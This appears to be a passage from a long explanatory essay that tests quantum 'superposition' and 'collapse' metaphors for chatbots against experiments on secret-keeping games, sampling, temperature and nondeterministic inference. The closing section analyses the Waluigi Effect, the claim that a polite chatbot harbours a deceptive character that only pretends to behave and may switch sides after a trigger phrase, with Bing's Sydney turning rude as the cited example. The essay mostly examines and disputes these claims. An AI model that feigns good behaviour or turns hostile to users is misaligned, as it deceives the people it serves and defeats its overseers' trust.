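With three numbers to choose from, the model confirmed a guess nearly three times in four, and with thirty it never did. Huang and colleagues suggest that models estimate how likely a guess is to be right instead of checking it against a number they have already chosen. With ten numbers, a guess is right only one time in ten, so "no" is more likely to be correct. A model that used this estimate to answer "yes" in exactly 10% of trials would still have scored 1. Most of the models instead almost always gave the likelier answer.

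The sum here should be 1 for the card, the die and a quantum system alike. A ten-faced die, rolled only when somebody asks, shows each number with some probability, and the ten probabilities add up to 1. A quantum system with ten possible results has ten squared amplitudes, which also add up to 1. The models that scored 0 or 2.18 fit none of these pictures. Their answers did not come from a single distribution over numbers, because each question added new context, and the answer depended on the question's wording as well as on the supposed number. Describing these models as holding a superposition of objects, even with the physics removed, therefore makes their behaviour sound more orderly than it was.

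The same researchers tested whether answers stay compatible over a long game. They asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing its supposed object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A game ended when no object on their list of 60 fit all the answers. GPT-4o completed 27 of 200 games, and its contradictions came after about 75 questions on average. GPT-4o-Mini completed none and lasted about 41 questions on average, though its failures were most common between the 20th and 30th questions. Shanahan and colleagues' description would therefore probably have held in most games of only twenty questions.

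Huang and colleagues blame the contradictions chiefly on the lack of a stored object, but their own controls make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. When they named the object for GPT-4o at every step and also supplied the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. Much of the trouble must come from comparing the objects, which would also be a problem for a player who had the object written on a card.

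### Writing the secret down

Shkolnikov ran the missing check on two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the basic version, the prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". When asked later which option it had chosen, the model spread its probability across the ten. In the control version, the prompt also said that the secret choice was option 8, and the model then gave that option about 99.9% of its probability. When asked for the option's value instead of its number, both models gave the correct value in all 160 cases.

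These models report a card accurately when there is one to report, so poor recall or inaccurate reporting does not explain the spread in the basic version.

Shkolnikov also let the code draw an answer, put it into the conversation and asked again. The model kept to the drawn option in about 99% of branches. When asked why it had chosen that option, it gave reasons that fit whichever one the code had drawn. When a chatbot tells a player why it thought of an elephant, the model probably composed that reason after the elephant had appeared.

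Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment but interpreted it differently in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They had one model guess which of ten numbers or objects another model had secretly selected. After each turn, they copied the conversation, asked the second model for its target in the copy, and continued the original without that question. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the object game, and at least once in every dialogue. The researchers set GPT-4o to take its most probable answer, so random draws in its own replies don't explain the changes.

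Luo and colleagues read this as an internal belief drifting from one target to another. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no belief to drift, since each probe comes after a longer conversation and shows only what the model favours at that point. He found similar drift when there was no chosen target, and essentially none when the instructions stated one. Improvisation alone would also produce drift, because a chatbot that answers "no" to a question about its current favourite then needs a new one.

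One of Luo and colleagues' own results fits Shkolnikov's reading. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its answers to the probe steady, which cut the drift from 37% of turns to 14%. Another model, acting as judge, still found contradictions in every dialogue. The training made the target the model reported more stable without making its answers in the game consistent with that target.

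Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that part of the problem does not depend on how good the model is. In hangman, a host picks a secret word and a player guesses letters. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "hat", and the player guesses C. A host whose word is "cat" must accept the letter, and a host whose word is "hat" must reject it. A chatbot that sees only the conversation has the same probability of accepting the letter in both cases, so it cannot be sure to answer correctly, even if it chooses at random. It could be sure only if the conversation identified the word, which would then no longer be secret.

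The proof leaves open the possibility that such a chatbot will go undetected. It can accept the C, then settle on "cat" and finish a game that looks fair. To expose the improvisation, Baldelli and colleagues split the conversation at a chosen point. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about different words that fitted equally well. A host with a real secret would confirm the revealed word and reject the rest. Ordinary chat models failed this test at every size the researchers tried. They confirmed several words, rejected all of them, or denied the word they had revealed in another branch.

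In a second version, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness for a medical student to diagnose. The failure is more serious there because the student may get coherent answers from a patient who never had any particular illness.

The remedy is to record the secret in text that the model can use but the player can't read. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested this in a footnote, using either a hidden monologue or an encoded note in the visible dialogue. Baldelli and colleagues built agents with private notes that the software feeds back to the model at every turn, and found that this restored consistency. Many current models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and it might well contain a word for hangman. But standard chat interfaces discard that text between turns, so the word is gone by the time the player guesses a letter.

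If the model writes its choice in a note, the note fixes the object, like a card in an envelope. Regenerating the final reveal will then give the same object each time, but regenerating the reply in which the model wrote the note can produce a different one. The result of the test therefore depends on the whole program around the model, including what that program keeps, and on how far back the user rewinds.

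### From objects to characters

Shanahan and colleagues use the game as an analogy for a chatbot's character. They argue that the chatbot never commits to one fully specified role, just as it never commits to one object in the game.

The analogy needs some adjustment for commercial chatbots. If hidden instructions tell the model to be a cheerful pirate called Nell, her name and occupation are in the context from the start, and every regenerated reply will be consistent with them. The instructions probably don't specify whether Nell has children. If the user asks, one reply may mention a daughter in Bristol, while a regenerated one may say she never had children. Nell is therefore only partly decided at the start, and each reply the user keeps settles a little more about her.

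Another difference is that a game of twenty questions ends with the answerer naming a single object, while a conversation can end with most of the character still undecided. If the user asks who is really speaking, the model generates the answer in the same way as every other line of its dialogue. So even if "collapse" only means the narrowing of possibilities, it rarely ends with one fully specified character.

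### How the phrase spread

Other researchers soon applied the word "superposition" to things besides characters. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) objected to treating a language model as an individual with stable values and proposed seeing it as a superposition of perspectives. They used "perspective" more broadly than "character", to include the viewpoint of a computer log or of code that thousands of people wrote.

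They draw the quantum parallel openly, writing that a prompt induces a single observed perspective just as measurement collapses a particle into one observed state. Shanahan and colleagues had instead placed the collapse at the sampling of a token, which at least resembles a measurement because its result is uncertain. A prompt comes earlier and fixes the probabilities of what follows. Its counterpart in the interferometer would be the equipment that prepares the photon before it reaches any detector.

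The experiments used psychological questionnaires and involved no physics. Kovač and colleagues gave the questionnaires to a version of ChatGPT after exposing it to unrelated material. In one experiment, it first had a short conversation about chess, grammar, jokes or another everyday topic. In others, the question followed an encyclopedia paragraph on a style of music or appeared inside computer code. The conversations and the code formats significantly shifted the scores for all ten personal values and all six cultural values. The music paragraphs significantly shifted nine of the ten and four of the six. A conversation about jokes, for instance, produced a higher score for indulgence than one about grammar.

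This is good evidence that a questionnaire score describes a model in a particular context and should not be reported as the model's own values. It is not evidence of superposition in the physicist's sense. The method has no amplitudes and no test for interference. It also has no random result to correspond to collapse, because the researchers always took the model's most probable answer. They varied only the context and the order of the answer options.

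Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) took the title of their paper, *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, from a phrase they credit to Shanahan and colleagues. They take it to mean that a model has read enough about many real and fictional people to be able to play them already. They used this idea to train models for role-play without copying a stronger one. They collected profiles of 3,902 characters from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and had a chatbot write questions for each character and answer them with the profile in view. They then trained the model on these dialogues with the profile cut down to a brief introduction, so that it had to supply the rest from what it had learned earlier. When another model had to pick which of four characters the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, was playing, it chose correctly about 90% of the time.

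This method is not quantum either, and the title's metaphor plays little part in it. Lu and colleagues describe an untrained model as showing "an average of these roles". That is accurate for a single token, since the 0.206 probability of "Arr" was a weighted average of the doctor's and the pirate's, but it is misleading for a whole speech. The first few words shift the weights, so the speech sounds like a doctor or a pirate and rarely like a mix of the two.

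*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) also uses the word, listing "representational superposition" among the causes of regular cultural patterns in models' output. "Representational" implies a claim about how the network stores information, which is closer to the separate meaning of "superposition" in interpretability research. Shanahan and colleagues were careful not to make any such claim about their characters.

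## Whether observing a chatbot collapses anything

Writers who say that a chatbot "collapses" disagree about when. Kovač and colleagues attribute the collapse to the prompt, and Shanahan and colleagues to the sampling of each token. Popular accounts often add an observer. The ICT&health blog column *LLMs and Schrodinger's Word* (2025) describes an unwritten word that hovers "in semantic superposition" until somebody prompts the model, and identifies the observer as "us—or more precisely, the prompt itself". In *The Quantum Librarian*, the first essay of a newsletter, a physicist writes: "The measurement is your prompt. The collapsed state is the answer."

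The physicist denies that a language model is a quantum system, and the column only draws a comparison, but both suggest that asking a chatbot a question, or looking at its answer, turns many possibilities into one. Following a single token from the prompt to the reader shows which step does this.

### From the prompt to the reader

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, uses the example of a customer-support program. When a customer writes about a refund, the model's next token can start one of four actions: looking up the order, passing the case to a human, asking for clarification or denying the request.

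When the customer submits the message, the software adds it to the context. The network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, don't change, and the same parameters can serve many other conversations. *The Quantum Librarian* describes a "vast superposition of human expression" in those parameters that collapses when somebody asks a question, but whatever the parameters hold is still there afterwards. The prompt does narrow what the model is likely to write, which is called conditioning, but all four actions remain possible.

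Next, the network computes a score for each action. In the example, softmax turns scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A standard network applies the same layers in the same order at this stage, and under controlled conditions it produces the same list of probabilities every time. Hydari and Iqbal point out that it does not explore random paths. The network computes the list for this message only after the customer sends it, whereas the column describes the possible words as hovering before anybody prompts the model.

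Then ordinary code picks the token. It lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generates a pseudorandom number. If the number is 0.70, it falls in the second stretch, between 0.637 and 0.839, and the case goes to a human. The program has now selected an action, although nobody has seen it.

Chat software usually shows tokens on the screen soon after the code samples them. If it held the reply back for an hour, or crashed before showing it, the stored text would be the same. Reading happens after the text is generated, so it changes only what the reader knows.

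| Step | What changes | Token selected by this point? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting the prompt | The context | No |
| Computing the distribution | The list of probabilities | No |
| Drawing the token | The context, which gains one token | Yes |
| Displaying the token | The screen | Yes |
| Reading the token | The reader's knowledge | Yes |

Some systems complicate the third step to save time. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model accepts or rejects them. Rejected tokens never join the reply, so the selection happens when the software accepts a token, which doesn't require a reader either.

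Plenty of sampled text has no human reader. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used a Gemini model to annotate 391,562 chat messages because there were too many to annotate by hand. The model ran at a temperature of 1, a setting at which the code draws tokens at random. The researchers checked its annotations on a sample of 560 messages and on every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and software counted the rest.

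A user who types "I am watching you" may well get a different reply, because those words join the context. They would have the same effect even if the user then left the room. A reader who answers the chatbot also influences the conversation, because the answer becomes part of the context for the next reply.

### Reading the probabilities without disturbing them

A program can copy the four probabilities to a file before the draw, and if the pseudorandom number is still 0.70, the case still goes to a human. The draw only adds a token to the context. It does not collapse the distribution, because the probabilities stay the same and the program can draw from them again.

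By contrast, measuring a photon's path in an interferometer changes the photon's state unless the photon was already certain to be on one path. With both paths open, every photon reaches detector D0. If an experimenter adds a device between the beam splitters that records the photon's path without absorbing it, the device reports one path, not the two amplitudes, and leaves the photon with an amplitude on that path only. The amplitudes then no longer cancel at D1, so each detector receives half the photons. A less sensitive device would reveal less about the path and preserve more of the interference.

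| | Photon between the beam splitters | Next-token distribution |
|---|---|---|
| One reading gives | One path | Every probability |
| Effect on what follows | Share reaching D0 falls from 1 to 1/2 | None |
| A new draw from the same state | Impossible after the measurement | Possible, and may give another token |

*The Quantum Librarian* correctly explains that quantum measurement does not need a conscious observer, because interference vanishes once information about a particle's path leaks irrecoverably into the surroundings. But this makes the comparison with chatbots harder to defend. Computers that run language models hold the probabilities of possible next words in memory, and some services send the likeliest ones to users. Recording these alternatives doesn't change what the chatbot writes, as it should if they interfered with one another the way a photon's paths do.

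The essay nevertheless describes possible meanings as "held in interference with one another" until the answer destroys them. Interference requires amplitudes, so this description fits badly with the essay's statement that the mathematics of the two cases is entirely different. A probability mixture is a simpler way to make sense of the idea that no single possibility explains the output. In the ship example, the mixture's probability of "Arr" was neither the doctor's figure nor the pirate's.

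A user can press the regenerate button and get one of the other possible answers, although the physicist also writes that the first answer leaves them "annihilated". Moore and colleagues found that ChatGPT's export files keep both the old and new replies as separate branches of the same conversation.

The idea that readers cause collapse fits better with QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that Crease and colleagues describe as treating a measurement result as an update to our information about a system. Somebody who reads "Arr" also updates, becoming more confident that a pirate is speaking. But a reader of a printed novel does the same, even though its words were fixed long ago. QBists also still need the rules of quantum theory to predict that every photon will reach D0, whereas ordinary probability is enough to describe the reader's update.

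### Temperature and seeds

If observation doesn't make replies differ, the program's settings and arithmetic must. The best-known setting is temperature. The code divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature enlarges the differences between scores and a high one shrinks them. Hydari and Iqbal give the results for their four actions.

| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
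|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Pass to a human | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the pseudorandom number 0.70 selects the order lookup instead of the human, because the first stretch now runs to 0.869. At 2.0, a denial is about four times as likely as at 1.0. The network's scores are the same in all three columns.

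The code can also drop unlikely tokens before it draws. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, it would keep only the first two actions and rescale their probabilities to about 0.76 and 0.24. A setting that somebody may have chosen months earlier thus removes the other two before the draw.

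The ICT&health column explains temperature reasonably well and compares the process to rolling dice. It reports that DeepSeek continued "The future is..." with "unwritten" at a temperature of 0.8 and with "squiggly" at 1.2. One continuation at each setting is too few to show what temperature did, since either word might have come up at either setting.

The random draws are also repeatable, because the generator's starting number, called the seed, determines all of them. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that gives two copies of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the same prompt and seed. The two copies should write identical text even though the script samples at a temperature of 0.8. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models, that lets users set a seed for each request.

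Textbook quantum theory has nothing like a seed. Two photons prepared in the same way can give different results, and the theory includes nothing else about either photon that would determine its result. *The Quantum Librarian* calls such an outcome "genuinely undecided" and says language models are analogous. That is a fair description of the network, which contains nothing that fixes the next draw, but it is wrong about the whole program when the seed is fixed and the arithmetic is repeatable. In that case, the prompt, parameters, settings and seed determine the entire reply before the first token appears.

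An operator could replace the generator with a device that measures photons. Each draw would then depend on a real quantum measurement, but that measurement would happen in the device and still not involve the person reading the reply.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

An operator can turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which makes most software choose the most probable token every time (greedy decoding). The same prompt should then always produce the same reply, but on a busy server the replies often differ.

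In September 2025, Horace He measured the effect in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

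The differences came from rounding. Computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. In his extreme example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

He found that the calculations in a typical pass through a language model do not depend on which parallel processor finishes first, though many engineers had blamed that unpredictable order. The main cause was that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The number of requests changes from moment to moment, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up long sums, which can change the last digits of the results. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, such a change can put the other one on top, and the rest of the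 reply then follows from a different context.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation and calls the cause "not stochastic, but numerical". In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a smaller Qwen model ran one prompt alone and then in batches. Its reply changed at the 58th token in a batch of 8 but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. The test shows that batch size can change a greedy reply, but not how often it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of processors can also change the reply. In its experiments with models that reason at length before answering, small early rounding differences could lead to different chains of reasoning.

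These results qualify the argument based on regenerating the reveal in twenty questions. Identical transcripts leave a model in the same state only if the arithmetic also runs identically. In He's experiment, two randomly chosen runs would have produced the same full text less than 8% of the time, even though the model used no random sampling. A different reveal after regeneration could therefore come from rounding, even at temperature zero. But a rounding difference in the second run wouldn't mean that the model had secretly chosen an object in the first.

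Rounding also affects ordinary sampling because it changes the probabilities the code draws from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore studies variation in the token probabilities instead of only comparing finished texts.

He then changed the software so that it added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The fix increased the time a smaller model took to handle 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, and LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34% with its own version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such work that exact repeatability is an engineering problem and not a fundamental limit. In textbook quantum theory, by contrast, better engineering cannot make identically prepared photons all take the same path when somebody measures their path.

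People outside a conversation can therefore affect the chatbot's reply by sending their own requests to the same server. The effect is the same whether or not anyone looks at the result.

### Whether a character exists only when sampled

The idea of collapse also appears in arguments about AI welfare, which concern whether AI systems have lives that can go well or badly for them. *one reason why we might be especially uncertain about ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares three candidates for the subject of such a life: the underlying model, the participant in one conversation, or a short-lived simulacrum that exists for a single "processing event". The post does not endorse any of them.

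The third view, which the post calls the Simulacra View, relies on the superposition metaphor. The post treats a simulacrum as "dormant in the superposition," and therefore nonexistent, until sampling picks it out. On this view, language models create an astronomical number of subjects, each too short-lived for anyone to measure its welfare and act on the result.

A commenter objected that a simulacrum might exist to the extent that the network runs computations relevant to decisions on its behalf, whichever token the code then draws. A single pass through the network could then contain many simulacra. The commenter added that requiring sampling has an odd consequence, because the network runs the same computations even when nobody samples a token.

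Suppose the model writes a 50-token speech for the pirate in about 50 passes, sampling one token after each. A user then pastes the same speech into a new conversation with the same opening. The network processes all 50 tokens together, in a stage called prefill, and computes the same activations apart from small rounding differences, but no code samples any of those tokens. On the Simulacra View, a pirate existed in the first case but not in the second, although the network did nearly the same calculations in both. Training raises the same problem, because the network processes huge amounts of existing text without sampling it.

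The draw takes a few lines of ordinary code that compare a number with a list. A defender could reply that it matters because it makes the program act, but it would still be strange if the pirate's existence depended on those lines and not on the network's calculations.

Another difficulty, which the commenter doesn't raise, is that the code samples tokens rather than characters. If the next token is "The", which the doctor and the pirate might both say, nothing about the draw determines which of them it brought into existence. The post also sometimes describes the event as a turn of the conversation, but in an analogy with doctors who take over from one another, it describes the event as a sentence. A reply of 20 sentences and 300 tokens would then create 1 subject or 20, or 300 if each draw counted as an event.

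The objection is stronger than the commenter's own alternative. The mixture formula describes only the output, so the fact that many characters could have written the next word does not show that the network runs a separate computation for each. Counting the simulacra in a single pass would require evidence about the network's activations. Using the language of probability from the start would have made it clearer that a character with a weight of 0.4 is a possibility in a description, and may not be something that already exists in the network, inactive until a draw selects it.

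### Quantum language in a clinical report

Clinicians have recorded quantum vocabulary in at least one patient's mistaken beliefs involving AI. In *Machine Madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe a 41-year-old man who came to an emergency department after calling the police in fear. He had been working long hours with AI tools and sleeping little. He wrote about AI "quantum research", considered himself a pioneer, and believed unseen forces were targeting him because of his work.

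The patient also used cannabis and anabolic steroids and had a history of drug-induced psychosis. Caldwell and Ho thought his use of AI had probably made his symptoms worse, partly by reducing his sleep, but one case is not enough to separate the effect of AI from that of the drugs. They do not report that he believed that the chatbot itself was a quantum system or that his attention collapsed it.

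Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The researchers selected people who had reported harm, so the figures don't show how common such beliefs are among users in general. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that talking to a chatbot causes or worsens psychosis.

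## The Waluigi effect and the claim that characters collapse one way

In the accounts described so far, a collapse can end with any character that fits the text. Cleo Nardo argues in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) that it tends to end with one kind of character, a rebel who was only pretending to be well behaved. Nardo calls the pretender a waluigi and a sincerely well-behaved character a luigi, after Nintendo's amiable Luigi and his scheming counterpart, Waluigi. According to the post, a chatbot starts as a superposition of both and will collapse to the waluigi for good in a long enough conversation.

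If chatbot characters did collapse only one way, every polite chatbot would eventually become hostile to its user. The argument depends on a claim about how probabilities change from token to token, which readers of the Waluigi post soon checked with arithmetic.

### Bob and the croissants

Nardo's main example is a prompt for GPT-4 in which Alice tells Bob he hates croissants, and he agrees that they are terrible. She tells him he loves bacon and eggs, and he agrees that no other breakfast is fit for a patriot. The user's question follows, and the model writes Bob's answer.

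A reader who saw this on the first page of a novel might guess that Bob lives under a tyranny that dictates what people eat for breakfast, and that he secretly likes croissants. If it came from a romantic comedy or an advertisement, he could be sincere. The model has learned from all these kinds of text, so according to the post, Bob is a superposition of croissant-haters and secret croissant-lovers.

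Nardo gives three reasons to expect a waluigi wherever there is a luigi. Rules tend to appear in texts near examples of people breaking them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody there will discuss them. Describing a character takes a lot of information, but turning that description into its opposite takes very little more. Stories often pair a hero with a villain who has the reverse of the hero's traits. These claims are about texts and descriptions and don't depend on quantum physics. They make it plausible that the waluigi has some weight at the start, but they don't show how much.

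Nardo argues that the collapse goes only one way. A waluigi sometimes does things that a luigi would almost never do, such as declaring a love of croissants. A chatbot that is partly waluigi therefore has some chance of doing so at every token, and a single such line permanently eliminates the luigi. No line can eliminate the waluigi in the same way, because a waluigi pretending to be a luigi will say whatever a luigi would say. Nardo concludes that waluigis are "attractor states" of the model.

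The post's evidence consists of published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned rude and stayed rude. But people published those conversations because the chatbot had misbehaved, so they don't show how often it did. A rude reply also stays in the context, where it makes further rudeness more likely whether or not a hidden character has emerged.

### Amplitudes that are only weights

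*The Waluigi Effect* says that each simulated process has an "amplitude" in the superposition. For a character s and a context c, this amplitude is P(s) × P(c | s), the character's weight before the prompt times the probability that the character would have produced the prompt. Dividing by the total for all characters gives P(s | c), the weight in the mixture formula. Unlike quantum amplitudes, these amplitudes have no phase and are not squared to get probabilities.

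Two weeks later, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (Nardo, 2023) made the comparison with physics more formal. The post treats everything in the model's context window (the text the model can read at once) as the state of a system, and compares a probability distribution over such states with a quantum state. The entries show where the two differ.

| | Quantum state | Distribution over texts |
|---|---|---|
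| Entries | Complex numbers | Probabilities |
| What adds up to 1 | The squared sizes of the entries | The entries themselves |
| Rule for one step | Multiply by a unitary matrix | Multiply by a stochastic matrix |
| Can two contributions cancel? | Yes | No |

A unitary matrix keeps the sum of the squares fixed and can contain negative or complex numbers, as the beam splitter's does, whereas a stochastic matrix contains only probabilities. Nardo nevertheless describes both columns as superpositions of definite states. I added the last row, but it follows from the others.

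The quantum vocabulary also encouraged a conclusion borrowed from physics. In the comments under the Waluigi post, Nardo considers double agents, triple agents and so on, and guesses that they "probably interfere with each other in a non-interesting way". Characters weighted by probabilities cannot interfere in the physicist's sense.

### A luigi who always says A

One commenter simplified the argument to an example with two possible outputs, A and B. The luigi always says A, the waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 1/2.

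A luigi produces a run of n A's with probability 1 and a waluigi produces it with probability 1/2ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the waluigi's weight after that run is

(1/2ⁿ) / (1 + 1/2ⁿ) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

The chance that the next letter is B is half of this weight.

| A's so far | Weight of the waluigi | Chance that the next letter is B | Chance of at least one B by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.250 |
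| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 0.469 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 0.4998 |

The last column approaches 1/2 and never passes it. The chances of the first B arriving at the first, second and third letters are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the full series sums to 1/2. So half of all conversations never contain a B, however long they run. Nardo's argument leaves out this possibility. A chance of switching at every step makes a switch certain only if that chance doesn't shrink too fast, and here every A shrinks it.

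We can get the same answer more quickly. As with the doctor and the pirate, the texts have the same probabilities as if somebody had secretly picked a character at the start. A luigi never says B and a waluigi eventually does, so the chance of ever seeing a B equals the waluigi's starting weight.

The weights don't drift towards the waluigi on average either. Let w be the waluigi's present weight. With probability w/2 the next letter is B, and the weight jumps to 1. With probability 1 − w/2 it is A, and the weight falls to (w/2) / (1 − w/2). The expected new weight is

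(w/2) × 1 + (1 − w/2) × (w/2) / (1 − w/2) = w/2 + w/2 = w

After three A's, for instance, the weight is 1/9. It then has a 1/18 chance of jumping to 1 and a 17/18 chance of falling to 1/17, so its expected value is still 1/9. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Nardo states in the *Remarks* that the "amplitudes" are exactly martingales if the model can read unlimited text, and approximately martingales otherwise.

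Nardo replied to the commenters that the two characters are not symmetrical, because the luigi's share can grow only slowly while the waluigi's can jump to 100% in one token. That is true in this example, but the jumps are rare enough to balance the slow decline in the waluigi's share the rest of the time. The Waluigi post also links the asymmetry to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence each token provides on average about who is writing. When the luigi writes, each A provides one bit of evidence. When the waluigi writes, the average is infinite, because a luigi can never write a B. This difference affects how quickly a reader finds out who is writing, but it doesn't make either character more likely.

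The post's claim that no behaviour can eliminate a waluigi is also too strong, because sustained good behaviour is evidence against one. Both characters might say any single A, but the probability of ten in a row is 1 for the luigi and 1/1024 for the waluigi.

Nardo conceded that the commenters might be right about the mathematics, then proposed a better-disguised waluigi. Training would already have removed any waluigi that said B half the time, leaving only those that wait for a particular phrase before changing sides. Better disguise slows the updating, since a waluigi's weight falls much more slowly if it says B only once in a hundred letters, but the chance of ever seeing a B still equals the waluigi's starting weight.

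The averaging argument doesn't apply to a trigger phrase from the user, because the user's words don't come from the mixture. A user who happened to type the right phrase could shift the weights a long way. But the chatbot would then have changed because of something in that message, whereas the post claimed that it would change sooner or later anyway.

### What happens when the model forgets

Other commenters defended the original claim by pointing out that a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it eventually loses access to old evidence.

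Suppose that only the last ten letters count in the two-letter example. The strongest possible evidence for the luigi is then ten A's, which still leaves the waluigi a weight of 1/1025. Each new letter therefore has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B. Because this chance no longer shrinks, a B eventually comes with probability 1. If the waluigi says only B after the first B, the last ten letters will always include a B and the luigi can never return.

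Forgetting breaks the martingale because it discards evidence in the luigi's favour. With ten A's in view, another A leaves the waluigi's weight at 1/1025 instead of lowering it, while a B still raises it to 1. The expected weight after the next letter is therefore about 1.5 times the current weight.

The time before the switch depends heavily on memory length. With a ten-letter memory, the average wait once ten A's are in view is 2,050 letters, but with a twenty-letter memory it is about 2.1 million. A better-disguised waluigi shortens the wait, because a run of good behaviour is weaker evidence against it. In Nardo's example in the *Remarks*, the waluigi starts with a weight of 0.1 and has a 0.1 chance of dropping the pretence at each token. The chatbot switches in 10% of conversations if its memory is unlimited, but in all of them if its memory is ten tokens, after an average of about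 268 further tokens.

Nardo's calculation assumes that the software deletes the oldest token each time it adds a new one, which real chatbots don't usually do. In a comment on the *Remarks*, Neel Nanda questioned whether this happens much in practice, since the larger version of GPT-4 could read 32,768 tokens and users seldom filled that space. Another commenter noted that software can keep the opening of a conversation while deleting later parts. If the opening contains a token that only a luigi would write, the luigi can last indefinitely. A third reported that OpenAI's programming interface returned an error when a text was too long and left developers to decide what to cut. That commenter's own software replaced old messages with a summary.

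A model can also fail to use text that is still in its window, and one commenter said recall gets worse as the context grows. This would produce some of the same effect, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum for the waluigi's weight, so it doesn't prove that a switch must happen.

The observations don't settle the matter. A commenter under the Waluigi post thought switches seemed to happen too soon for forgetting to explain them, given how much text GPT-3 could read. Another commenter had never seen a switch and suspected that people were picking out the striking cases.

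### Whether the switch is permanent

Nardo accepted the point about limited memory but withdrew the claim that the switch is inevitable, writing that the new version was "more pedantic and less dramatic" than the post. A chatbot may get stuck in another way first, such as repeating one word endlessly. Nardo later added that waluigis are not the only such traps, or the most likely ones.

It is also doubtful that the collapse is permanent. In the two-letter example, a B rules out the luigi completely because luigis never say B, but in fiction, bad behavior doesn't always rule out a good character. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect* pointed out that good characters pretending to be bad are also common, such as the gruff man with a heart of gold. The commenter thought that a user could restore Sydney's manners by congratulating it on fooling its creators with its rude act, but did not report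 trying this.

Another reader estimated that one suspicious line might raise the waluigi's weight to 0.95. A story that returned to the luigi would have to go from good to bad to good, which happens less often than a plain betrayal. This is a reasonable case for one-way change, but it depends on how often each kind of plot appears in the training text. If most villains in that text reformed, the luigi would get more weight by the same arithmetic.

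Whether a waluigi can switch back also depends on the sampling code. Tomek Korbak noted under the *Remarks* that softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a waluigi can always switch back. Nardo answered that at a temperature of zero, the model can get completely stuck. The trap would then be permanent, but there would be no random draw to cause a collapse.

### Three ways to combine two characters

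Readers could also take the Waluigi post literally when it says that the model's logits, the scores it computes before softmax, will be a "linear interpolation" of the logits of all the simulacra. Averaging scores gives a different result from averaging probabilities, and adding quantum amplitudes gives yet another.

Suppose the luigi would praise croissants in the next line with probability 0.001, the waluigi would do so with probability 0.5, and the two have equal weight. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.2505, or about 25%.

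With only two outcomes, averaging the logits is the same as averaging the log odds. These are −6.91 for the luigi and 0 for the waluigi, so the average is −3.45, or a probability of about 3%. The luigi's extreme reluctance lowers the result far more than it would in an average of probabilities.

If the characters were quantum states, one would take the square roots of their probabilities as amplitudes, add the two characters' amplitudes for each outcome, square the sums and rescale the results. Rescaling is necessary because the two characters mostly say the same things, so the squares no longer add up to 1. With all the amplitudes positive, praise gets (0.032 + 0.707)² = 0.546 and everything else gets (0.9995 + 0.707)² = 2.913, so the probability of praise is 0.546 / 3.458, or about 16%. The other quantum figures come from changing the signs of the waluigi's amplitudes.

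| Method | Probability of praise |
|---|---|
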